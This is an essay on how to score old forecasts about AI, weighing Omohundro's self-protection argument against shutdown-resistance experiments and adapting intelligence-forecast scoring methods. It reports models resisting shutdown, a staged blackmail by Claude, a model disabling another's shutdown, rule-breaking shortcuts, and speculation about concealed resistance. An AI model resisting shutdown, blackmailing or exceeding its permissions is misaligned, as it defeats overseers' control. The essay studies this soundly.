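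Essays on AI can also have two counts. One covers what the author expected to happen, including any conditions, and the other covers only the claims whose antecedents held. This is difficult because essayists usually state an antecedent vaguely, without specifying how to measure it.

### Phrases that hide conditions

The phrases below recur throughout the old essays. The reader has to decide what each one means from the text, before looking at what happened.

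| Phrase | What it leaves open | How to settle it from the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "By default" | Which precautions count as special | List the precautions the author calls for beyond the ordinary practice of the time |
| "Sufficiently advanced", "sufficiently powerful" | The threshold | Find the ability that the argument relies on, and put the threshold there |
| "Unless explicitly counteracted" | Whether trying is enough, or the attempt has to succeed | Count any measure aimed at the tendency, whether or not it works |
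| "Almost all", "almost any" | Which cases are exceptions | Copy out the exceptions the author names, and allow few others |
| "Goal-seeking", "rational" | Which real systems qualify | Use the author's own definition |

"Unless explicitly counteracted" is probably the most misleading of these qualifiers. If it means successfully counteracted, the claim is only that a tendency will be present unless something removes it, which could hardly be false. If an unsuccessful attempt also counts, the claim isn't trivial, but it covers very few systems in 2026, because AI companies train all their main models to follow instructions and avoid harm. The best evidence therefore comes from comparing the same system with and without a specific countermeasure.

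### Omohundro's chess robot, condition by condition

Omohundro stated his claim about self-protection in a paper, a lecture and a blog post, so a reader can piece the antecedent together from his own words. It has five parts:

- The system tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions in the world that are most likely to achieve it.
- It has at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions.
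- It is "sufficiently advanced" (the paper) or "sufficiently powerful" (the lecture).
- Being turned off would get in the way of its goal.
- Nobody has explicitly counteracted the tendency.

The consequent is that the system will tend to try to stop people from turning it off. In the lecture he said it would "act strongly" to prevent this, but he did not claim that it would succeed.

Some of the antecedent is quite definite. Omohundro told his audience that he didn't care whether a system used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, so nobody can exclude language models on the grounds that he had another kind of AI in mind. In his 2016 post, he went further and applied the drives to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, insect hives and bacteria. He made an exception for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thought them irrelevant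 to most real systems.

The requirement that the system act in the world explains why ordinary chess programs don't refute Omohundro. In its 2018 post, Responsible Intelligent Systems objects that a chess program searches only through chess moves. Resisting shutdown isn't a chess move, so the program can't consider it, however much computing power it has. But the group also grants that a program with options beyond the game could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro described. It therefore accepts the conditional but denies that chess programs satisfy the antecedent. On this view, a chess program that anyone can switch off isn't evidence for or against the conditional.

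The threshold is vague, and the lecture supports two versions of it. The argument about shutdown requires only a low threshold, a system that can foresee being turned off and act to prevent it. But Omohundro also said that powerful systems would converge on one architecture "through the process of learning and self-improvement", and for part of the talk he assumed that all AIs want to be rational. This suggests a high threshold, at which a system has already rebuilt itself into something like the rational agent of economics. A language model that resists shutdown therefore supports the claim only at the low threshold, and one that complies counts against it only there.

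### What the shutdown experiments found

Experiments on language models now give some evidence about the low threshold. In 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its Claude 4 model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

A case like that shows what can happen but not how often. In what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on answering in 88% to 95% of runs.

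When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they added that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when they told it that the instruction outranked every other one. However, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), an analysis of how law might govern AI agents, most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and outranks what the user types.

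Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no advance warning of the shutdown, the model complied immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The researchers counted anything else as a failure, including an attempt to hand in its answers early, so a failed run did not necessarily involve sabotage. When they told the model beforehand to comply, 84% of runs passed. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, every run passed. Every run still passed when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one, and the same wording worked for o3 and o4-mini.

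The researchers also ran a control in which the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. The researchers concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions and that the experiment was not good evidence of a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

These experiments show little about ordinary use. *The Law of Stop* notes that the dilemmas are stylised, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody has real-world base rates. It cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least common motives for misbehaviour, at about 16%.

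Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, also tried to make the situations realistic. They gave ten models seven computing tasks that an office assistant might handle. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, which in most versions broke the rules. Some shortcuts interfered with shutdown controls, but others involved actions such as taking another team's credits, so the results don't measure shutdown resistance alone. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases.

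A conditional forecast should be scored on the cases where its condition holds. The 5.1% rate is unsuitable because it averages over eight versions of each task, including one in which the shortcut was useless. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the approved route, so that only the shortcut could finish the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline version, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. Stressing the task's importance had no comparable effect. So the models took shortcuts more often when they needed them to reach the goal, which is roughly what Omohundro's argument implies, although even then most runs contained no violation.

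### Why the models resisted

Whether these results support Omohundro's argument depends partly on why the models behaved as they did. Observing E is good evidence for "if A, then E" only if E would have been less likely without A. If language models resist shutdown for a reason unrelated to his argument, Omohundro predicted the behaviour correctly, but the results do little to support the argument.

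His argument never relied on a survival instinct, although many people took the Google DeepMind results as a point against him because the team had found none. In his argument, the chess robot resists shutdown because it can't play chess when it is off. The researchers found much the same reasoning in Gemini's written thoughts, where the aim was to finish the maths or at least save progress. The control fits his argument too. Once the model has handed in its answers, shutdown no longer threatens the goal, so the condition in his argument isn't met and he has no reason to expect resistance.

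Readers argued about this in the comments on the Google DeepMind post. One held that the models had followed exactly the reasoning that people had worried about for decades, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed it. He expected such instructions to work only as patches, and the reasoning to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. Another reader replied that resistance can be narrow, where a model resists because shutdown would stop the particular task it has been given, or general, where training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. This reader argued that the narrow kind fully explains the experiments, so they are no evidence for the general kind.

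Omohundro's 2016 sentence about playing good chess requires only narrow reasoning. His 2008 abstract says that drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", which is easier to read as a claim about general reasoning, though it could also mean that narrow reasoning will appear almost everywhere. A scorer should record the narrow and general claims separately. There is fairly good evidence for the narrow claim but hardly any for the general one.

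A different explanation is that the models were solving a puzzle and thought the user wanted them to get round the shutdown, in which case they weren't resisting anybody. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Among failures that came after a warning to comply, the share was 89%.

Language models may also be imitating people. In a University of California study, models protected other models from shutdown (Fortune, 2026). Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had had good interactions with earlier. One researcher said the prompts had not stressed the importance of any task. A second Fortune article (2026) reported the researchers' suggestion that the models might have learned this behavior from human data, since people try to protect those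 they care about.

Omohundro's argument doesn't predict this, because turning off one model doesn't normally prevent another from finishing its work. If imitation explains the behaviour, some of the resistance in other experiments might also come from imitation, and P(E|not A) would be higher than he assumed. But imitation alone doesn't explain why Gemini stopped resisting as soon as it had finished the maths. Each explanation could be right in different experiments, and nobody has yet clearly distinguished between them.

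### Whether the antecedent held

Most of the antecedent held at the low threshold in the maths experiments. The models were pursuing a task, could work out that shutdown would interrupt it, and could act to prevent shutdown. It is less clear whether anyone had "explicitly counteracted" the tendency. Developers had trained the models to follow instructions, but the basic version of the experiment did not instruct them to allow shutdown, so it is the closest available match to the case Omohundro described. Adding that instruction is the kind of countermeasure he had in mind.

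Judged this way, he did reasonably well on three models and less well overall. He claimed in the lecture that the argument applied to "almost every" sufficiently powerful system, but Thorstad thinks that most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A defender might answer that the three models with the highest resistance rates were also the most capable, and the others had not reached the threshold. This might be right, but it sets the threshold after seeing the results. Someone could test it by rerunning the basic version on newer, more capable models. If the defender is right, and developers have not trained the behaviour away, most of them should resist.

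The experiments also provide evidence about how hard the tendency is to counteract. Omohundro wrote in 2016 that he had "seen no evidence that it's extremely hard" to give AIs goals aligned with human values, but that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a sentence in the prompt, which is about as simple as a proposal can be, worked in every run. This somewhat weakens his claim about simple proposals. The evidence against it would be stronger if the models had had a realistic chance of escaping shutdown, or if researchers had followed them for longer than one short task.

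The claim remains untested at the high threshold because no language model has rebuilt itself into an economist's rational agent. The resistance of o3 and the compliance of Gemini are therefore not evidence for or against it.

MIRI's circle once published a more definite threshold. *Big-picture strategic awareness* is a mid-2010s page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained their ideas about AI alignment. It concerns an agent that chooses actions for their consequences and comes to understand that it is an AI running on a computer, that the programmers around it have beliefs of their own, and that the wider world can affect its goals. Once such an agent sees that it can't act after a shutdown, "we expect the AI to by default reason" that it doesn't want to be shut down, and to ask how to prevent it. Developers would need to have solved the shutdown problem by then. According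 to the page, the algorithms of the time were nowhere near this understanding, even if people tried to explain the situation to them.

Current models are well past what the page describes as out of reach. They can state all four facts about themselves, and Gemini's written reasoning addressed how a shutdown would affect its task and whether the situation was a test. One could still argue that models don't reason about consequences consistently enough to count as the kind of agent the page describes. But on the most natural reading they have passed the threshold, so the forecast can be scored, and the result is mixed. Models sometimes look for ways to avoid shutdown when it conflicts with their task, but they don't appear to do so routinely, and clear instructions have usually been enough to stop them.

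Some defenders say that a model that really understood its situation wouldn't openly resist, because it would know that resistance is futile. This is a reasonable point about strategy and a reason to treat good behaviour in tests with caution. However, Arbital made a claim about how the AI would reason, without adding that it would conceal this reasoning until it could win. Anyone who adds that condition now is making a new forecast, which should carry a new date.

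### The charge of unfalsifiability

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three founders of the AI company Mechanize, argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for AI catastrophe can't be tested. They were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They took its thesis to be that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, but they did ask for predictions about earlier systems. They wrote that a theory of deep learning that makes no such predictions is "functionally unfalsifiable".

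They also wrote that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone, though they thought the theory would most naturally predict such plots. The two complaints conflict. If the theory predicts plots today, their absence counts against it, so it is falsifiable. If it predicts nothing about today's models, the absence of plots is irrelevant. The essay is more convincing if we separate the thesis into a conditional about superintelligence, which nobody can test yet, and a claim that current training gives AIs alien preferences, which people can investigate now.

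A commenter who signs as S.K. answered the essay's complaint about missing plots by arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so one that destroyed humanity would gain nothing. He is saying that the forecast's condition has not been met, which is fair because Yudkowsky and Soares had already stated that condition in the book. They distinguish the time before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after, and their prediction of extinction applies to the latter.

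But Yudkowsky and Soares also cite weak models as evidence for their theory. Their online appendix lists six kinds of incident, including the blackmail by Claude and tests in which several models chose to let a human die to preserve themselves. They say the list looks just like what their theory predicts. If misbehaviour by today's models raises their confidence in the theory, good behaviour has to lower it. This follows from the same formula as before, with the theory in place of E and misbehaviour in place of A. Their confidence before looking must be a weighted average of their confidence after seeing misbehaviour and after not seeing it, so it can't go up in both cases.

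The two changes needn't be equally large. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so one would expect friendly chatbots whether or not the theory is true. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since sharing food is consistent with a plan to poison everybody. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people know much more about why colleagues bring cookies than about what training does to a language model. But Yudkowsky and Soares have to apply the same caution to evidence that favors their theory. A blackmail threat in a staged test is weak evidence if a confused or role-playing model would have made the same threat.

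Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp line between before and after. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which can't take over the world either. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about dragons that will roast their keepers once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Whether or not this argument about danger is right, gradual progress is useful for scoring because it creates intermediate systems that an author can make predictions about. The Arbital page contains such predictions, so the charge of unfalsifiability doesn't apply to everything this group has written.

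One reader of the essay objected that an argument about a future system can be valid without any evidence from present ones. This is true, but a valid argument guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, and Thorstad disputes a premise of Omohundro's argument. He argues that even if staying switched on helps with one of an AI's goals, it might conflict with others, such as respect for what people want, so one can't infer that the AI will resist being switched off without knowing what else it values and how much. He also points out that Schlatter and colleagues did not study a task in which carrying on would cause any significant harm. The models' behaviour on maths problems is therefore weak evidence, for either side, about what they would do in such a task.

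An unmet condition is a fair defence when the author stated it before the outcome and other people can tell whether it holds without looking at the outcome. Omohundro's defence against the chess programs passes easily, because anyone can check whether a program considers actions outside the game. "Sufficiently advanced" fails if the only sign that a system is advanced enough is that it resists. The defender also has to apply the condition to favourable evidence. Someone who cited o3 in 2025 as proof that Omohundro was right can't dismiss a comparable model's compliance by saying that language models are too primitive to count.

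A claim such as "if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die" passes the first of these tests and could well be true, but nobody would survive to see it confirmed. The world's survival so far counts neither for nor against it, so readers have to judge it by its argument and by any predictions its authors made about weaker systems.

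## Turning vague wording into probabilities and scores

Even when a claim's condition held, its author seldom said how confident they were. Soares and Fallenstein wrote "We expect", and Omohundro wrote "will". A failed forecast should count less against an author who meant 60% than one who meant 95%, but we can't tell from the wording alone which the author meant.

Intelligence agencies have the same problem, because their analysts also describe possible events in words. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) reports that many people in those agencies resisted scientific measurement of their accuracy and preferred critical reviews. In 2012 the same researchers and a fourth colleague published a method for scoring intelligence documents, which is probably the best starting point for scoring old essays on AI.

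### How differently people read the same word

In a 1983 study, people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. An official definition doesn't solve the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" to mean a probability above 66%. Psychologists gave sentences from the panel's reports to more than 300 American adults per phrase and calculated the range that best fit their interpretations. For "likely", it was 45% to 65% by one method and 40% to 75% by another. For "very likely", which officially means above 90%, the range started at 65% or 75%, depending on the method.

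These readers took the panel to be less confident than it was. Readers could easily make the same mistake about an essayist who wrote "likely" when he was almost sure. Essays on AI come with no scale for converting such words into probabilities, so the best a reader can do is look for places where the same author used the same word next to a number.

### From a document to a list of probabilities

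The method comes from Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They first rewrote every statement about the future as a plain assertion that something would happen in a stated period. They removed expressions of probability but kept the rest of the original wording, however vague. The team's slides on this step, *Rules for Composing Event Statements* (2011), include a sentence from a 2006 American intelligence report that new jihadist networks were "increasingly likely to emerge". The team changed this to a statement that there would be such networks between April 2006 and April 2007. Where a document gave no dates, the researchers chose them.

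Several readers then received the list and the whole document. *Reader Instructions*, the sheet they worked from, asked them to estimate how probable each event was from the author's perspective, as they understood it. An answer of 50% meant the author thought the event as likely as heads on a fair coin. Readers could leave an event blank, for example if they saw two possible meanings. The researchers averaged the answers for each event to get its inferred probability.

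Other people, who don't see the document or the probabilities, judge whether the events happened. Their list doesn't show whether the author expected each event or its opposite. Each rater works alone and chooses one of five answers, from true to false, with "I don't know" in the middle. If one rater reaches a verdict and the other answers "I don't know", that verdict counts.

This separation would be valuable for essays on AI because a rater who has just read Omohundro's lecture and found it convincing may stretch "resist" to cover an incident that only roughly fits. A rater who has never seen the lecture has less reason to do that.

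### Three scores for a forecast about Iraq

Lehner and colleagues illustrate their method with six events from a declassified American intelligence estimate of January 2007 on Iraq's stability. This table adds squared errors to their figures.

| Event, from January 2007 to mid-2009 | Average reading | Did it happen? | Absolute error | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist what they see as Kurdish encroachment | 0.88 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.014 |
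| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence | 0.83 | No | 0.83 | 0.689 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of stability | 0.83 | Yes | 0.17 | 0.029 |
| Syria gives exiled Iraqi Baathists a safe haven | 0.85 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Syria does too little to stop foreign jihadists entering Iraq | 0.85 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq | 0.50 | Raters disagreed | Not scored | Not scored |

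Call the probability p, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The mean absolute error is the average of |p − o|. Over the five scored events it is

(0.12 + 0.83 + 0.17 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 5 = 0.28.

The paper gives an average error of 0.33 "for these six forecasts". Even with the Turkish event included, whose error would be 0.5 whatever happened, the average is only 0.32, so 0.33 seems to be a small mistake.

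The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², which comes to about 0.16 here. Lower is better for both scores. Someone who answered 50% to everything would get a mean absolute error of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25.

The Brier score is the better choice because absolute error rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 75% likely. If she says so, her expected absolute error is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, but if she claims to be certain, it falls to 0.25. Her expected Brier score is 0.19 if she is honest and 0.25 if she claims certainty. Lehner and colleagues used absolute error because it is easy to understand, but acknowledged that forecasters can improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. Scoring old essays by absolute error would favour authors who sounded sure of themselves.

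Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, the researchers group events by their inferred probability, rounded to the nearest tenth, and compare that rounded figure with the share of events in the group that happened. Five events are too few for this method, but all five probabilities are close to 0.85 and four of the five events happened, or 0.8, so the calibration error is about 0.05.

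Most of the error comes from one rater's verdict that outside actors had been a major driver of violence in Iraq. No other rater was willing to judge the question. If that rater had said they were not a major driver, the mean absolute error would have been 0.15 and the Brier score 0.02. "Major driver" is no vaguer than most phrases in essays on AI, so the scores of those essays could easily depend as heavily on one rater's opinion.

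### The test on fourteen documents

Lehner and colleagues tried the method on fourteen documents about Iran, Iraq, Sudan, South Africa and terrorism. Nine came from the geopolitical forecasting company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two from the American intelligence agencies. The documents contained 237 events. The raters settled whether 187 of them had happened, and found that 115 had.

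The readers agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean they always gave the same number and about 0 would mean their answers had nothing in common. Still, one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62% for the same documents. When two raters both gave a verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time.

If two raters are each right with probability a, independently of each other, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 79% implies that each was right about 88% of the time. Lehner and colleagues found that correcting their results this way made little difference. But the correction assumes that raters make independent mistakes, which fails when the same misleading news story leads both to the same wrong answer.

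The probabilities inferred from the documents were well calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by only 0.11 on average. For example, 41 of the 51 events in the 90% group happened (80%). The mean absolute error looks poor at 0.356, because events that did not happen had an average inferred probability of 52%, against 74% for events that did.

Lehner and colleagues attributed the contrast to what analysts choose to write about. Analysts leave out obvious forecasts, so few probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, and they mostly describe what they expect to happen, so most probabilities are above 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% still has an expected absolute error of 0.42. If every group of events in the study had been perfectly calibrated, the mean absolute error would still have been about 0.32. Miscalibration therefore accounts for only about 0.04 of the observed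 error of 0.356, and the rest comes from the uncertainty expressed in the documents. The Brier score, calculated from the paper's calibration chart, was about 0.20. Giving every event the overall frequency of 61% would have scored 0.24, so the documents contained some information, but not much.

An error score depends partly on how hard the questions are, so an essayist who writes only about hard questions can get a mediocre score, while one who fills an essay with safe claims will get a good one. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against other people's extreme predictions. That record is good evidence of his judgement about which bets to take, but it doesn't show that he is better at foreseeing large changes than someone who tried to foresee them and was right half the time.

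### Whether hindsight inflated the scores

The readers interpreted eleven of the documents years after the events, so hindsight could have led them to read more confidence into the forecasts that came true. Lehner and colleagues checked for this by having the same readers interpret three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 in March 2011. If hindsight had inflated the other scores, the gap between events that happened and events that didn't should have been smaller for 2011. It was larger, at 0.37 for 2011 compared with 0.15 for the others. Lehner and colleagues concluded that their data contained no evidence of inflation.

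This is weak reassurance, because the two groups of readings covered different documents. Some years are easier to forecast than others, and a large part of the 2011 gap comes from a single document on Sudan, for which readers assigned an average probability of 7.5% to fourteen events that did not happen. Two months of 2011 had also passed before anyone read the forecasts.

The printed numbers are also inconsistent. The paper's separate results for the three 2011 documents combine to a gap of 0.22 and a mean absolute error of 0.40, but its summary lists 0.37 and 0.31. By the combined figures, the early readings still separated the events better than the late readings did, but their average error was slightly worse.

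Fischhoff's experiments suggest a better test, in which one group reads a document knowing the outcome and another group reads the same document without knowing it. Lehner and colleagues did not claim that their finding was general, and they recommended including some readers who know little about the subject. For essays on AI, few people understand the argument but haven't followed the news.

### Whether readers put their own beliefs aside

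The method also assumes that people can report what a text says without mixing in their own beliefs. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner used a version of it to compare 41 American intelligence reports with a prediction market run inside the intelligence agencies. Five experienced analysts gave their own probabilities for 99 questions, then read the reports and estimated what each report implied. The mean absolute error was 0.30 for the market and 0.42 for the reports.

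They checked whether the analysts' own beliefs had influenced these estimates by comparing both each analyst's personal forecast and their reading of the report with the average reading. The forecast and the reading fell on the same side of that average in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from unbiased readers. They called the effect small and said the analysts had done a reasonable job.

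The psychologist David Mandel disagreed in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (2019). He found a correlation of 0.52 between what the analysts believed and what they said the reports implied. The analysts' own forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.19, were about as accurate as the market's and better than their readings of the reports, which scored 0.25. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

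The correlation is weaker evidence of bias than Mandel thought, because analysts and report writers know many of the same facts. If both think a coup unlikely, an accurate reading of the report will match the reader's own belief. The 61% figure is better evidence in this respect, because it compares readings of the same report on the same question. But Mandel was right that the design risked biasing the analysts, since they had to give their own estimates just before interpreting someone else's text.

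Other results from 2018 are more worrying. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities they inferred differed by 50 percentage points or more. The reports also seemed poorly calibrated, unlike in 2012. Only eight of the 24 events to which they seemed to give about a 70% chance happened. Stastny and Lehner could not explain this, but suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

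People who read Yudkowsky in 2026 probably have stronger feelings about AI risk than these analysts had about their reports. A study of his essays should therefore ask readers to interpret his wording before asking what they believe themselves. It could then check whether readers who think AI catastrophe is likely systematically find more or less confidence in the same sentences than readers who don't.

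### Graders who disagree about the same futurist

Disagreement about outcomes can matter even more than disagreement about wording. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Ray Kurzweil, credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, a figure from one of the reviews Kurzweil had commissioned. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, using a version archived from the time. He found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct (7%), or 7 of 62 if he included some doubtful cases. The volunteers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues had arrived at 42%.

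Part of this spread arises because the graders used different lists, and the rest mainly because they differed in strictness. Luu read each prediction as written and gave no credit for near misses. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that by the early 2000s machines would turn speech into text so that deaf people could follow what others said. Luu marked this wrong because the technology worked very poorly even in 2010. A lenient grader might have accepted any product on sale at the time.

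Graders can also get different results from the same ratings, depending on how they combine them. Armstrong later had volunteers rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale, and about 12% of all the ratings were "true". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only three averages rounded to "true". He called the 12% meaningless as a measure of accuracy because volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip. His objection is sound, but rounding the average is a harsh rule. If seven out of ten people call a prediction true and three call it false, the average rounds only to "weakly true".

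Also in 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, reported on a larger exercise to test whether people who think seriously about the distant future are hopeless at predicting it. He picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction, to avoid choosing people famous for being right. Arb Research, a small research firm, collected 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction and searched them for predictions with software and by hand. Contractors put each prediction in one of three categories: unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, and ambiguous or a near miss. They also rated how hard each prediction had been to make, from things already generally known to things no trend pointed to.

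Karnofsky looked mainly at predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of these right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky found Asimov's successes the most impressive and called the overall record "fine". In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, the report on the exercise, Leech (2022) similarly judged that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

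Luu objected that Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages instead of counting them as wrong. If ten predictions are right, ten are wrong and ten are near misses, accuracy is 50% by Karnofsky's method and 33% by Luu's. Luu also found entries that he didn't consider predictions. One, which the graders had marked unambiguously right, was a string of questions about computers in professional sport, including whether the public would lose interest if results became more predictable.

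Arb Research offered a small payment for every correction, which revealed some of these disagreements. Heinlein had predicted that a giant radar net and an "electronic brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The graders marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. A reader pointed out that Heinlein had meant central control of every plane. The person who compiled the data agreed and proposed changing the mark to "ambiguous", but the reader still considered the prediction clearly wrong.

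### When authors grade themselves

Forecasts may be easier to score when the forecaster gives probabilities, remembers what she meant and grades them herself within the year. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In August she reviewed them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

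Some of Cotra's forecasts were easy to grade. She had given 80% to an AI solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got full marks. It was harder to grade her forecast, also at 80%, that an AI would organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. Fable judged that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, Sol judged that it probably hadn't happened, and Cotra recorded it as unclear.

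The hardest forecast to score was Cotra's 20% chance that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra at first assumed that the milestone had been reached. Readers replied that the agents couldn't yet explain their results well enough to write the paper. She decided that the forecast was ambiguous as worded but "beaten in spirit", because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

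Suppose the year had ended in August. Two of the ten forecasts had clearly come true, five clearly had not, and the other three (the party, the paper and an AI-made visual novel) were in doubt. If all three are resolved in Cotra's favour, her Brier score is 0.10, which is very good. If all three go against her, it is 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. The whole difference comes from how someone grades three vaguely worded forecasts.

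### Adapting the method to essays on AI

The method needs several changes before anyone can use it on Omohundro or on Soares and Fallenstein. The biggest problem is that it excludes most conditional claims. Under the 2011 rules, researchers wrote each event without its condition, then did not score the accuracy of any event that depended on a purely hypothetical one. For example, they did not score the 2006 intelligence report's forecast that al-Qaeda would fracture if it lost its main leaders in rapid succession. Almost everything in Omohundro's lecture would be excluded for the same reason. *Rules for Composing Event Statements* includes a plan for grading causal links separately, but that plan, like the material conditional, counts a link as accurate when neither event happens.

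For a conditional claim, readers should estimate how likely the author thought the event would be if the condition held. Without seeing the essay, raters should then judge separately whether the condition was met and whether the event happened. They should leave the claim unscored if the condition was not met.

Forecasts with open time horizons are almost as troublesome. Lehner's team could reasonably assign a year or two to a forecast about Iran, but nobody can say which year Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote in 2006 that people might not get round to solving Friendly AI in time. Readers could give probabilities for several fixed dates, such as 2016, 2026 and 2056. The organisers should set these dates, and define any other vague thresholds, before anyone grades an outcome. If readers' answers for a date are spread across the whole probability scale, the text implies no forecast for it.

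An essay's claims tend to be right or wrong together. Nearly all of the five sentences in which Soares and Fallenstein committed themselves to claims about the behaviour of AI systems depend on whether capable AIs pursue goals consistently. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, n outcomes provide only as much information about the author's average accuracy as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five claims are equivalent to about 1.7 independent claims, and even fifty are equivalent to fewer than two. A calibration curve for a single essay would therefore mean very little. Pooling essays by many authors on different subjects would be more informative.

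Averaging the readings can also hide disagreement between readers. The three readers of the Iraq estimate gave 70%, 30% and 50% for Turkey eliminating the Kurdish safe haven. Their average suggests the author thought the chances were even, but only one reader read the text that way. Averaging also improves the Brier score. If the event had happened, the average reading would have scored 0.25, while the three separate readings would have scored 0.28 on average. It is better to score each reading separately and report the range, and when the outcome is in doubt, to do the same for each plausible outcome.

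Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast that his team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020 is a convenient example because it had a deadline and clearly failed. One reader might take "Our best guess" to mean 70%, while another might notice that he called the dates "only a guess" and settle on 30%. The Brier score is 0.49 at 70% and 0.09 at 30%, so we can't say whether he did better or worse than someone who answered 50% and scored 0.25. But a sceptic in 2001 who gave the forecast a 5% chance would have scored 0.0025, which is better than Yudkowsky's score on either reading.

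## Language models as readers of old texts

In August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Luke Muehlhauser had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read and grade four documents from before 2015. He asked it something like "How accurate or prescient does the document seem?" and which claims were most clearly false or uncalibrated. He then told it to look for mistakes in its findings and correct them, but otherwise did not steer it. He published the assessments, which he said he had not vetted, with his own one-line summaries.

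According to these summaries, Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* both got "the shape of the problem mostly right" but were mostly wrong about the technology. Some of the drives described in Omohundro's 2008 paper had appeared, although AIs had not taken the form he expected. The fourth document was a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Claude's main conclusion was that Yudkowsky was "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room".

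These verdicts are plausible, but the exercise gives little reason to trust them. Muehlhauser wanted a judgement based on what people knew in summer 2026, so Claude decided what each passage meant while considering how things had turned out. For example, whether Omohundro's drive for self-protection has appeared depends on whether a model avoiding shutdown to finish some maths problems counts, and nobody settled that before looking at the outcome.

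The questions also invited a mixed verdict. One mentioned prescience and the other asked for the worst errors, so Claude had reason to find some of each in every document. Asking for both is fairer than asking only about prescience, but a mixed verdict is hard to interpret without putting the same questions to a document that nobody considers prescient.

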